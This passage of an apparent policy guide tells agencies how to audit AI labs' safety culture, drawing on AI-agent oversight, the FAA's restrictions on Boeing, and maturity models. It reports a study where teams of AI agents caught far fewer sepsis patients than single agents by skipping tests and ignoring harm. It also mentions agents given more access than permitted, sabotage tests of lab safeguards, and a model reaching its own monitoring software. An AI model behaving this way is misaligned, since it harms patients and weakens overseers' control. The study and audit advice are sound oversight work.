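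| Time to notice | Time from the first internal report of an incident to the notice to authorities | Alerts, messages, the notice itself | Warnings travel slowly, or managers sit on them | Start the clock when lawyers declare an incident |
| Concerns answered | Number of safety concerns raised, and the share that got a reasoned reply within 30 days | Log of the speak-up channel, interviews with a sample of those who used it | Few concerns suggest fear, and few replies suggest neglect | Send automatic replies, or settle concerns in unrecorded chats |
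| Safety staff turnover | Share of safety staff who left or moved to other work in a year, compared with the rest of the lab | Payroll and staff lists | Safety staff have lost influence or faced retaliation | Count other employees as safety staff |
| Pay tied to release dates | Share of each approver's bonus that depends on releasing on time | Bonus plans and payments | People lose money by saying no | Drop the written target but promote whoever ships fastest |

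Most of these records are confidential, so an auditor would need at least the access of an AAL-2 audit.

Exceptions are hard to count. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that most labs' frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps, including pausing development, so a lab that decides not to pause under such a rule has not made an exception. California can also fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, and it is unclear what counts as a violation, so a lab's lawyers may not want anyone to keep an exception log. The auditor should therefore also ask for every case in which the lab used its discretion to choose the less cautious option.

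Under the Code, a company has 2 days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for most other serious harm. Each period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, but an auditor should count from the first internal alert or message about the event. The Code does not require a root cause in the first notice, so an unfinished investigation, OpenAI's reason for telling Australia late, does not justify missing the deadline.

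The 30-day limit for answering concerns is stricter than EU whistleblowing law, which requires an acknowledgment within seven days and feedback within three months. A lab can train and release another model in three months, so California's requirement of monthly updates is a better guide.

### The same number at two labs

Suppose two labs each plan 20 days of safety tests for a new model, but their testers get only 12. Both score 60 percent on testing time.

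At the first lab, testing has become more efficient because engineers automated the slowest tests after the manager wrote the plan. The team completes all 40 planned tests, finds two problems, and repeats the affected tests after the fixes. At the second lab, a vice president has moved the launch eight days earlier to beat a competitor. The team completes 26 of the 40 tests, and nobody approves skipping the other 14. The lab releases the model without knowing how it would do on them.

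A third lab reports that it allowed 100 percent of the planned testing time, but it planned only 12 days, and a year earlier it would have planned 30. So the auditor should also record how many days the lab planned for each release, how many of the planned tests the team completed, and who approved skipping the rest.

The average age of open corrective actions can mislead in a different way. Suppose a lab has 40 open actions, 30 of them 20 days old and ten 180 days old. Their average age is 60 days. When engineers finish the 30 newer ones, the average rises to 180 days, even though the backlog has shrunk by three-quarters. If the remaining ten are part of a slow rebuild of the monitoring software, and temporary safeguards are working in the meantime, the lab is doing well.

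Another lab also has ten open actions with an average age of 180 days. Its staff stopped logging new problems six months ago, and nobody is working on the old ones. If this lab had opened 50 trivial actions five days ago, its average would now be 34 days ((10 × 180 + 50 × 5) / 60), even though nobody had fixed anything.

An auditor can tell these labs apart by reading each lab's oldest serious actions one by one and counting how many actions it opened and closed each month, but can learn almost nothing from the average alone.

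Turnover is also hard to interpret on small teams. Suppose six of a lab's 30 safety staff leave in a year, a rate of 20 percent, while turnover in the rest of the lab is 15 percent. Even if safety staff were no more likely to leave than anyone else, there would be a 29 percent chance of losing six or more. The auditor shouldn't read much into the gap, but should still ask the six why they left, because one credible account of retaliation matters more than the percentage.

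### Who answers for an AI agent's work

When an assessor traces a mistake at an aircraft factory, they normally find that a person made it, but at an AI lab an AI agent may have made it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites a company figure that AI generated half of Google's new code by early 2026. Labs have come to rely on AI more since then. A lab can switch off or retrain an agent, but the agent can't answer to a regulator, so somebody at the lab has to answer for its mistakes.

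Chan and colleagues define oversight of AI research and development as understanding the process and exercising informed control over it. They worry about an "oversight gap" between the oversight a lab needs and what it achieves. AI agents can widen the gap by producing more work than people can review, or by leaving people without the hands-on knowledge to spot errors. Agents can also narrow the gap, because they leave detailed logs and a lab can monitor them continuously, which human employees would not accept.

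An assessor should begin by asking who gives agents their permissions. Chan and colleagues suggest each lab keep a list of the actions its AI systems may take and the level of human approval each action requires, including none. They consider this one of the easiest of their 14 proposed measures to start with. The list shows what the lab intended, so the assessor should compare it with the access logs. A team in a hurry may have given its agents more access than the list allows.

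The assessor also needs to know who reviews the work AI agents produce. An engineer who approves 300 changes in an eight-hour day has an average of 96 seconds for each, so the approval means little. Chan and colleagues propose tracking how often AI-generated work turns out to have defects, by the level of review it received. This takes the most work of the oversight measures they recommend, and the results need careful interpretation. Labs probably send their riskiest work to their strictest reviewers, so strictly reviewed work could contain more defects even if the reviewers are excellent. A lab could avoid this problem by randomly choosing some ordinary work for strict review and comparing its defect rate with that of similar work that got the usual review.

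Another option is to tell an AI system to sabotage experiments in a copy of the lab's working environment, then count how often the lab's safeguards catch it. This doesn't show whether the AI would try sabotage without instructions, and the copy may differ from the real environment.

To find out who answers for errors, the assessor can pick 20 risky actions by AI agents at random from the logs, such as changing a monitoring rule or starting a large training run. For each action, the lab should name who granted the permission, who reviewed the action, and who would have had to explain a mistake. One person may fill more than one of these roles. If the lab needs a week of meetings to produce the names, it probably hadn't assigned responsibility beforehand. If the lab says "the review agent" approved an action, the assessor should ask who set up that agent and who checks its decisions.

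AI may also influence decisions that people formally make. If a model drafted the safety summary that an executive relied on to approve a release, the approval file should record that, along with the name of anyone who checked the summary against the raw results.

### An experiment with teams of agents

A lab that supervises each agent well may still have trouble with a team of them. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams built from the same model to study diffusion of responsibility, in which members of a group fail to act on a problem that any of them would have dealt with alone. Psychologists have studied this effect in people since the 1960s.

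In one task, the agents wrote software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. Their instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95 percent of sepsis cases and a business goal of keeping the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. The agents could not meet both goals, so they had to decide which to favor. The test included 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so the software had to treat at least 27 to meet the safety goal. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so meeting that goal would have cost at least $1,445 per patient ((27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100).

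In some runs, a single agent did the whole job. In others, an agent acting as project manager divided it among eight coding agents that could not message one another. The researchers typically ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five Claude models.

With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis patients caught by the teams' software was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's, a difference of about 16 or 17 of the 28 patients. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about five for Opus 4.1 and one for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, the agents built a news recommendation tool that had to avoid misinformation while attracting views. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at three points, and the other models' gaps were between 12 and 17. A lab therefore cannot predict how a team will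 behave from tests of a single agent, or from how the same team did on another task.

The agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished software, notice harm, or try to fix harm they had noticed. They tended to keep to their own assignments. This is often desirable, since an AI agent that freely goes beyond its instructions can be dangerous, but it meant that no agent took responsibility for the whole project. In the sepsis task, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average across the models. When Srinivasan and colleagues adjusted for whether any agent had tested the software, noticed harm and tried to fix it, the difference shrank to four points, so these three behaviors accounted for about 84 percent of it. In the news task, they helped explain the gap consistently for only one model.

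The remedies that many labs would try first were unreliable. Having agents review each other's work did not close the gap, even when reviewers were told to focus on safety. A group chat helped only some models. The best remedy was to have the project manager set out the safety requirements in a document and to make a lead agent responsible for the safety of the whole system. In the sepsis task, this brought teams back to about the level of single agents. In the news task, it worked for every model except Opus 4.6, which remained eight points behind.

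The researchers also tested teams on ten consulting assignments, ranging from waste management at a car plant to evading sanctions. With Opus 4.1, another Claude model rated teams' proposals as less ethical than single agents' proposals. When the teams had an independent ethics lead, their proposals were rated more ethical than those of single agents. The gap between single agents and teams without an ethics lead was smaller for most of the other models.

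The results for the remedies are stronger evidence than the 84 percent figure, because the researchers chose which teams got a safety lead. The adjustment relies on statistical associations and on a Claude model that read the transcripts. The model already knew how each run had ended, which could have biased its judgments, although it had to support each finding with an exact quotation. The study covers only Claude models, and a higher safety score isn't always better, since software that treated every patient would get a perfect score but would cost $4,000 per patient. Two of the researchers work at Anthropic, but they reported a very large gap for one of its most capable models, so there is little sign that they favored the company.

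Assessors should ask for safety tests of agents working in the teams the lab actually uses, and should not accept "the agents check each other" as a safeguard. They should also ask which agent, and which person, is responsible for the combined result. The remedy carries a risk, because the lead agent in the software tasks could change any file in the project. A lab that adopts this remedy should supervise its lead agent more closely than any other.

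### Models in use before release

Labs use new models internally before releasing them to customers. Assessors can miss this use if they organize their files around public releases. Brundage and colleagues include it in the scope of their proposed audits.

Suppose a lab gives 400 employees a new model on March 5, and they let it run experiments and edit code. The safety assessment ends on April 20, and the lab releases the model on May 1. The release file correctly shows that the assessment ended 11 days before release, but it omits that the model had already been working inside the lab for 46 days when the assessment ended, possibly with access to the systems the lab would use to detect the model's mistakes.

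An auditor can use access logs and computing bills to find when a lab first ran a model. Some of the early use was probably testing, since staff need some access to a model to assess it. The auditor should therefore count the days from the model's first real work rather than its first run. If the model's changes went into software that other teams depended on, the lab was using the model for real work, even if it describes that use as a test.

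### Reorganizations between reviews

Labs also reorganize often. If a randomly chosen third of a lab's safety duties passed to new people each quarter, only about a fifth would still have the same owner after a year ((2/3)^4 ≈ 0.20). An annual review's record of who is responsible for each duty would then be mostly out of date by the next review.

The auditor could keep a list of about 20 duties, such as reading alerts at night, approving restarts and answering reports from staff, and ask the lab every quarter who does each. A new name is not a bad sign in itself, but the auditor should ask the new person what the job involves and whether their predecessor handed over the open problems. A duty with no name beside it, or one that now belongs to "the leadership team", is much more serious.

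A lab can also break its promises by accident when it reorganizes. Under the EU Code, the executive who monitors a large company's risks must not also run activities that may create those risks, such as research or product development. A lab could break that rule by asking its head of risk to cover for a departing head of research.

Some events should trigger an immediate check. Naver, a South Korean internet company, promises in its framework to evaluate models every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold. An agency could similarly examine a lab every quarter and whenever its head of safety leaves, its safety team merges with another, or its agents gain a new kind of permission. The lab should have to report these changes within a week.

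These features of AI labs suggest four more measures.

| Measure | Definition | Record | What a bad value suggests | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent actions nobody answers for | Share of a random sample of agents' risky actions for which the lab can't promptly name the people responsible | Permission lists, access logs | Agents have power that no person supervises | Put one executive's name on everything |
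| Errors that passed review | Serious defects that independent reviewers find in a random sample of approved AI work, by level of review | Code history, incident files | Reviewers approve work without reading it | Classify serious defects as minor |
| Internal use before assessment | Days between a model's first real work and the end of its safety assessment | Access logs, computing bills, assessment sign-off | Tests protect customers but not the lab itself | Call real work "testing" |
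| Unowned safety duties | Share of listed duties with no named person, or whose new owner had no handover | Organization charts, on-call schedules, short interviews | Reorganizations lose track of dangers | Name people who don't know they have the job |

### When the measures become targets

A lab that knows what an auditor counts can improve the count without becoming safer. *SCOR* (2025), a proposed framework for responsible AI innovation, gives the example of an organization that adopts 90 percent of the recommendations from its meetings with users while quietly sidelining their most important concerns. It recommends pairing figures with interviews or surveys. An auditor could likewise interview ten people whose concerns are logged as answered and ask what the answer was.

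Kroll and colleagues object more fundamentally to treating a safety culture as something a company can install to reduce risk by a predictable amount. They argue that culture determines which actions people see as legitimate, such as a junior pilot overriding a senior one. A lab could meet targets for all 12 measures while its junior engineers believed that contradicting a vice president would end their careers. The measures are therefore most useful for deciding where an auditor should ask questions, and a lab should not make them goals for its managers.

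It helps if the auditor calculates the figures from raw records instead of accepting the lab's totals. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors set their own criteria and protect them against gaming. The definition of each figure should stay the same from quarter to quarter so that trends are visible.

Even raw records are incomplete if people avoid making them. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lists using non-approved communication channels as an example of misconduct. An auditor can ask the company when it last enforced that rule, and ask staff in interviews whether they take safety arguments to private messaging apps. If they do, the number of recorded objections may be falling only because people are raising them elsewhere.

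## Reaching a verdict and acting on it

At the end of an assessment, an agency has timelines, survey results, interview notes and a dozen measures, and some of this evidence will conflict. Officials have to decide what it establishes about the lab and how to respond. The FAA faced this task after a panel blew off a new Boeing 737 MAX in flight on January 5, 2024. Over the next two and a half years, the FAA restricted Boeing and then gradually eased most of the restrictions.

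### Combining the evidence

Assessors should judge one narrow claim at a time, because almost any evidence can fit a claim like "the lab has a good safety culture". A lab might make the narrower claim, for example, that its on-call engineers can halt a dangerous test at night.

| Source | What the assessors found | Could the lab have shaped it? |
|---|---|---|
| Records | The on-call manual gives engineers this power, and they halted four tests last year, all in the daytime | The manual, but probably not the automatic logs |
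| Survey | 85 percent of monitoring staff know who could stop a test tonight | Yes, by briefing staff |
| Interviews | Five of eight night-shift engineers would call a director first | Unlikely, since the answer embarrasses the lab |
| Inspection | In an unannounced drill at 2 a.m., the engineer waited 50 minutes for a director to call back | No |

The survey and the interviews can both be accurate, though they seem to conflict. Staff know who could stop a test, but that person is a director who is asleep during night tests. The assessors can conclude with high confidence that the engineers have halt authority on paper but don't use it at night.

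Averaging the four results would have hidden this. When sources conflict, assessors should check whether they cover different questions, people or periods before deciding that one is wrong. In a May 2024 Boeing survey, only 47 percent of respondents agreed that their team kept up its standards under schedule pressure, according to a memo from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2024). That December, the FAA said Boeing had made progress on its safety plan. Both could be true, because Boeing had only submitted the plan in May. To find out whether the pressure had eased, an assessor would need to repeat the survey question.

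Agreement between sources is valuable only if the sources could have disagreed. If ten engineers describe a canceled test but all heard about it from the same colleague, the assessors have only one source for it.

The report should state how confident the assessors are in each finding and define each confidence level. "High" could mean that at least two kinds of evidence with separate origins agree, including one the lab could not have prepared, and that no conflicting evidence remains unexplained. "Moderate" could mean that the finding rests on one good source, and "low" that it rests on a plausible account nobody has checked. Confidence is separate from seriousness, so a low-confidence finding that a model has access to the software that monitors it deserves a check the same day, while a well-proven lapse in paperwork can wait.

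### Letting the lab correct facts

The lab's right to correct factual errors in the draft should not extend to the conclusions. If the draft gives the wrong date for a test, or names a committee that no longer existed at the time, the assessors should check the record and correct the draft. If the lab objects that a delay was "reasonable in context", it is disputing a conclusion. The assessors can read its argument and then decide for themselves whether to change the conclusion.

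A corrected fact may undermine a conclusion. Suppose the draft criticizes a vice president for ignoring a warning, and the lab proves that the warning went to an address she had stopped using. The assessors should withdraw the criticism and ask why nobody noticed that the warning had gone unanswered. They should log every change the lab requested and their response, so the agency can see whether correcting facts turned into negotiating the findings. US inspectors general commonly print the audited agency's reply with their report, which lets the audited agency disagree publicly without editing the findings.

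### Written judgments, pass marks and levels

An agency can express its verdict as a written judgment, a score with a pass mark, or a level on a scale of maturity.

A pass mark is easy to apply and to defend against charges of favoritism, but it can let strengths cancel out a dangerous weakness. A company that scores 95 for competence, 95 for control and 20 for candor averages 70, so it would pass if the mark were 70, even though bad news doesn't reach its leaders. Companies just below the mark also have a strong reason to look for a few easy points.

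Levels avoid some of this if a company has to meet every requirement of a level to reach it. They also show managers what to improve next. But they are based on the assumption that all organizations improve in the same order, and a buyer may look at the number and skip the report.

In a written judgment, assessors can explain that a lab is good at testing but bad at listening, and what would change their minds. But two teams may describe similar labs differently, and an official who wants a particular supplier can read a long report selectively. The best approach for AI labs combines a written judgment with a few minimum requirements that strengths elsewhere cannot offset, such as having a named person who can halt a test at any hour.

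### The Capability Maturity Model

The US Defense Department has more experience with levels than any other buyer. In the 1980s its software was often late, over budget and full of errors, and it struggled to tell capable contractors from those that only wrote good proposals. The department founded the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University in 1984, and in 1986 the Air Force asked the institute for a way to assess contractors. Watts Humphrey, who had come from IBM, led the work. The institute published a first questionnaire in 1987 and developed it into the Capability Maturity Model, released in 1991.

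The model has five levels:

1. Initial: success depends on talented individuals, and results are hard to predict.
2. Repeatable: managers track cost, schedule and requirements well enough to repeat an earlier success on a similar project.
3. Defined: the whole organization uses a documented standard process, which projects adapt.
4. Managed: the organization measures its process and the quality of its products.
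5. Optimizing: it uses those measurements to prevent defects and improve the process.

Early evidence suggested that companies gained from moving up these levels. *Benefits of CMM-Based Software Process Improvement* (Herbsleb et al., 1994) reports data from 13 organizations. The median gain in productivity was 35 percent a year, though only four organizations supplied productivity figures, and the median fall in defects reported after release was 39 percent a year. The organizations had volunteered their results, and companies that tried and failed had little reason to take part. The researchers also worked at the institute that had created the model.

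Harter, Krishnan and Slaughter (2000) had better data, from 30 software products that one company developed over more than a decade. Products from more mature processes had fewer defects. The extra discipline took effort, but the reduction in rework saved more. Differences between companies could not explain the result because all 30 products came from one company, but changes in the company's tools and staff over those years might.

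James Bach, a software tester, made the best-known complaint in *The Immaturity of CMM* (1994). He argued that the CMM encouraged companies to pursue a higher level instead of better work, which he called "level envy". He also pointed out that successful Silicon Valley companies would have rated poorly. Once ratings helped win contracts, companies had a commercial reason to prepare for the appraisal. An appraisal might also cover only one division, while the sales department advertised the level as if it described the whole company.

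The space shuttle shows how much a good rating can leave out. The group in Houston that wrote the shuttle's flight software was one of the first to reach level 5. *They Write the Right Stuff* (Fishman, 1996) reported that the 11 most recent versions had a total of 17 errors. The rating was deserved, but it covered only that group's software process. NASA lost Columbia in 2003 because of how other parts of the organization treated strikes by insulating foam.

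An AI lab could earn a high level for disciplined engineering even if its executives overruled every objection to a release. An agency that uses levels should therefore require a lab to respond well to bad news before it can earn even the lowest level.

### How CMMC certifies defense suppliers

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is the Defense Department's current scheme for checking whether suppliers protect sensitive information. The department established it in 2019 with five levels, some of which required mature processes as well as security controls. It later cut the levels to three and dropped the process requirements, so despite its name, the scheme now mainly checks security controls.

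A supplier's level now depends on the information it handles. Level 1 has 15 basic requirements, and the supplier assesses itself every year. Level 2 has 110 requirements from a federal standard, NIST Special Publication 800-171. Depending on the contract, either the supplier or an accredited outside assessor checks compliance every three years. Level 3 adds 24 requirements, and government assessors check compliance.

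At Level 2, a company starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for most requirements it fails. A company with at least 88 points can get conditional status and 180 days to fix the remaining failures, but it must already meet the most important requirements. Combining a pass mark with a list of essential requirements solves part of the averaging problem.

The outside assessments have been harder to introduce. Many contractors would have needed one from November 10, 2026, but the department suspended that requirement in July (Alspach, *CMMC*, 2026). Self-assessments are still required. Government research had suggested that the outside assessment requirement would drive many businesses out of defense work (SC Media, *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements*, 2026). The program also had only about 100 third-party assessors, and experts said it needed thousands (Host,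 *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates*, 2026).

More than half of those who answered the department's request for comments supported the pause. Most of them were contractors who would have paid for the assessments, so their support is weak evidence about security. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports a more general criticism from Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, who said the program needs to be more dynamic and depend less on assessments of a single point in time. In October a reform task force outlined several short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

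Davies' criticism applies even more to AI labs, because a three-year certificate would outlast several generations of models. An agency should also train assessors before it requires their approval, or it may have to choose between waiving its own rule and losing its suppliers.

### How often a verdict would be wrong

Some verdicts will be wrong, however an agency expresses them. Nobody has measured the error rates of assessments of AI labs, so this example assumes them. It also assumes that one lab in five is dysfunctional, meaning that it regularly fails to notice or act on danger. Assessors are assumed to flag 70 percent of the dysfunctional labs and 20 percent of the sound ones. The table applies these rates to 100 imaginary labs.

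| Result | Dysfunctional labs | Sound labs | Share that are dysfunctional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any assessment | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| Flagged | 14 | 16 | 47% |
| Cleared | 6 | 64 | 9% |
| Flagged again by a second, independent assessment | 9.8 | 3.2 | 75% |

An agency that excluded every lab after one flag would be wrong slightly more often than right. A second, independent assessment would flag 70 percent of the 14 dysfunctional labs but only 20 percent of the 16 sound ones, so a second flag raises the probability that a lab is dysfunctional from 47 to 75 percent. That could justify serious restrictions, although one in four labs with two flags would still be sound.

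The improvement depends on the two assessments' errors being independent. If the agency surveys a sound lab and then interviews the same people, a team angry about a canceled project could complain both times and get the lab flagged twice over one grievance. If the second assessment only repeated the first, the probability would stay at 47 percent.

Coaching also undermines independence, but in the other direction, because it can get a dysfunctional lab cleared twice. With independent assessments, only about 3 percent of labs cleared twice would be dysfunctional (1.8 of 53). But suppose the six dysfunctional labs in the "cleared" row passed because managers had coached their staff, and the second team believes the same rehearsed answers. All six would pass again, along with about 51 sound labs. About 10 percent of the labs cleared twice would then be dysfunctional, so the second clearance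 would provide no reassurance.

A second assessment should therefore rely on evidence that rehearsed answers can't change, such as access logs, old messages or an unannounced drill. Sending a new team to ask the same people similar questions would cost almost as much, and the agency would learn far less from it.

### Choosing a response

An agency needs options between doing nothing and ending the relationship. This table lists six responses from mildest to most severe.

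| Response | When it fits | What should end it |
|---|---|---|
| Closer monitoring | One flag, or a serious concern with low confidence | Follow-up checks find no problem |
| Conditions | A specific weakness the lab can fix, such as no halt authority at night | Assessors see the fix work |
| Withheld payment | The lab misses a deadline for an agreed fix | The fix passes inspection |
| Limits on use | The weakness is dangerous in some uses but not others | Evidence that the lab can handle those uses |
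| Suspension | Strong signs of serious danger, or the lab blocks access | The danger has passed and assessors know its cause |
| Exclusion | Deliberate deception, or repeated failure to fix serious problems | A fixed term, then a new assessment |

Each step requires stronger evidence than the last because a mistake would do more harm. US procurement rules have long made a similar distinction. An agency can suspend a contractor on "adequate evidence", usually for no more than a year unless legal proceedings begin. To debar one, generally for up to three years, it normally needs a conviction, a civil judgment or a preponderance of the evidence. Suspension and debarment both apply across the executive branch, and officials may use them only to protect the government, not to punish.

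The agency doesn't have to take these steps in order of severity. If a lab's agents are breaking into other companies' systems, the agency should suspend their use immediately and ask about the lab's culture later. Whenever it imposes a restriction, it should also write down the conditions for lifting it. Otherwise the lab won't know what to fix, and officials may lift the restriction because they are tired of arguing.

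### The FAA's limits on Boeing

The day after the 2024 blowout, the FAA grounded about 171 similar aircraft. It knew little yet about why the panel had come off, but any of those planes could have had the same defect. On January 24 it approved an inspection process that would let them fly again. The same day, it refused any expansion of 737 MAX production (FAA, 2024). Boeing remained under restrictions because inspecting the planes would not fix problems in the factory that built them.

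The FAA limited Boeing's production of the 737 MAX to 38 planes a month, put more inspectors in its factories and those of its supplier Spirit AeroSystems, and gave the company 90 days to write a plan. It also spent six weeks auditing production. Boeing failed 33 of the 89 aspects of production reviewed at its Renton plant, a person familiar with the audit told Fortune (2024). The FAA did not use harsher measures, such as stopping 737 MAX deliveries altogether, according to another Fortune report (2024).

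Boeing's plan, delivered in May 2024, covered employee reporting, training, work instructions, suppliers and internal audits. Senior FAA officials met the company weekly to review its performance measures, and a team of specialists checked whether the changes worked. Inspectors also talked to employees about the changes (FAA, 2024). In testimony published by the Department of Transportation, the FAA said each measure had limits that would trigger corrective action. But Mike Whitaker, then the FAA's administrator, said no timeline or numerical targets determined when the production cap would end (The Irish Times, 2024). Having no targets kept Boeing from aiming at a number, but also made it hard for outsiders to tell whether the company had earned the later production increases.

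The cap had little effect at first. Investigations and a strike of almost eight weeks kept production well below 38 a month in 2024, and Boeing reached the limit only in the second quarter of 2025, according to *FAA allows Boeing to increase 737 Max production* (Yamat and Funk, 2025). The cap therefore limited production for about half a year at most before the FAA raised it.

| Date | What the FAA allowed | Evidence or reason it gave |
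|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Boeing could certify some new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft as safe to fly, in alternate weeks | A review of production quality |
| October 2025 | 42 aircraft a month | Inspectors' extensive reviews of production lines |
| May 2026 | 47 a month | The agency backed Boeing's decision to increase |
| July 2026 | Boeing could certify all new aircraft of both types | Eight months of similar findings whether Boeing or the FAA issued the certificates |

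The FAA had taken away Boeing's power to certify its own planes, for the 737 MAX in 2019 after two crashes and for the 787 in 2022 because of production problems. In returning that power, the FAA used the best evidence in this case. For months, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates in alternating weeks, which let the agency compare the results under similar conditions. The FAA (2026) reported "comparable production quality findings" in Boeing's weeks and its own.

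That comparison is limited because Boeing knew which weeks were its own and the FAA's announcement gave no figures. It would also miss defects that both Boeing and the FAA tend to overlook, since a certificate comes at the end of production. An AI agency could improve on the design by letting a lab approve its own minor model updates in alternate weeks, then having reviewers recheck a random sample without knowing who had approved each one.

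Good production results are also weak evidence of whether staff feel pressure. On September 12, 2025, the FAA (2025) proposed $3.1 million in fines, partly because a Boeing employee had pressed a member of the company's certification unit to approve a plane that the member had already found noncompliant, so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule. Seventeen days later, Boeing resumed issuing certificates through the same unit. The violations occurred between September 2023 and February 2024, so conditions might have improved by then. But the FAA (2025) based its decision to let Boeing resume on production quality, and said inspectors would observe afterward whether employees could report problems without retaliation.

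Stephanie Pope, who heads Boeing's airliner division, said in July 2026 that the company was using its safety management system to decide when it was ready to increase production (Catchpole and Shepardson, 2026, *Boeing focused on production, not new orders at Farnborough Airshow*). But the department's inspector general found in October 2024 that the FAA had not assessed whether that system was effective (Anchorage Daily News, 2024). The FAA may have done so since, and it has promised to keep assessing the system. Until it publishes the result, outsiders can't tell how far to trust Boeing's judgment of its own readiness.

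The same audit, the DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024), concluded that the FAA's methods for finding and resolving Boeing's production problems were ineffective. An agency that restricts a company should expect to have to fix some problems in its own oversight as well.

The FAA has kept some decisions separate. *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026) reported that in November 2026 Boeing had added the 737 to its production certificate for a second site, but still had to complete an FAA audit before it could deliver planes from there or speed up production. An AI agency could similarly let a lab keep running a current service but require a new check before it expands.

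### When the agency needs the supplier

Penalties work less well if the agency can't do without the company. Airlines waiting for planes couldn't easily replace Boeing, and soon after the FAA froze its production growth, Southwest said it expected fewer deliveries that year, according to Lincoln Daily News' *FAA halt to Boeing MAX production expansion to hit airlines, suppliers*. The Pentagon suspended its cybersecurity assessments partly to keep its suppliers. NASA was more willing to accept Starliner's risks because it wanted two spacecraft providers.

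If an agency has built its work around one lab's model, the lab knows that the agency probably won't carry out a threat to exclude it. Milder measures that the agency would actually use are more persuasive. The agency can freeze growth, as the FAA did, by continuing existing uses but adding no users, permissions or new kinds of work. It can also go back to an older version that it has already assessed, or require a person to approve actions that the model used to take alone.

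The agency should reduce its dependence on the developer before a bad verdict. It should keep its data and instructions in a form that another model can use, and run part of its work on a second supplier's model every few months to prove that it can switch. This costs money and may produce worse results for a while, but an untested backup is hard to rely on in an emergency.

Sometimes the agency will keep using a lab it considers unsafe because stopping would do more harm. A hospital system in the middle of an epidemic might be one case. An official outside the program that depends on the model should then sign a statement of the risk, the temporary safeguards and the date the exception expires. Assessors shouldn't soften the verdict to make the decision look easier. Their job is to describe the lab, and if they raise its rating because the agency needs the lab, the next official will base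 decisions on a false record.

### Penalties that teach companies to hide problems

A company that expects heavy punishment for every reported problem may stop reporting. Suppose a lab faces a $1 million penalty for an incident it reports, and the agency has a 10 percent chance of discovering one it hides. Hiding the incident then saves the lab money on average unless the penalty for concealment is more than $10 million. California's AI law caps fines at $1 million per violation, so at the same odds of discovery, concealment would cost a lab $100,000 on average, and the bad publicity from reporting could easily cost more.

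An agency can change this calculation by finding more hidden incidents, punishing concealment more harshly, or punishing honest reports less. US aviation has long used the third method. The FAA generally doesn't fine a pilot or suspend a license over an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days to a confidential system that NASA runs. The protection excludes accidents and crimes. An AI agency could offer labs similar terms for incidents they report promptly and fix, while keeping full penalties for those they conceal.

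The agency should still protect the public when it is lenient with a lab. If a lab reports that its monitoring has failed, the agency may have to limit how people use the model until the monitoring works again. It should explain that the limit addresses the danger and will end once the monitoring is fixed. It should not fine the lab for the disclosure or count incident reports against it when awarding the next contract.

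Very small penalties have the opposite weakness. The FAA proposed $3.1 million in fines against Boeing, the most the law allowed, but Boeing took in that much revenue about every 25 minutes in 2024. Boeing paid the fines in January 2026, according to The Safety Mag's *Boeing paid US$3.1-million FAA fine over widespread safety violations*. The limits on production and certification probably mattered more to the company, because it could not pay to have them removed.

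Publicity can also hurt companies that are honest about their problems. Senate investigators were right to want Boeing's survey on schedule pressure, and the public learned something important from it. But another company's lawyers might advise against asking staff such a revealing question. An agency can address this by requiring the survey, with the same wording every year, and by responding to a poor first result with monitoring and deadlines. It should reserve the harsher responses for a lab that gets the same poor result again after doing nothing about the first, or that changes the question.
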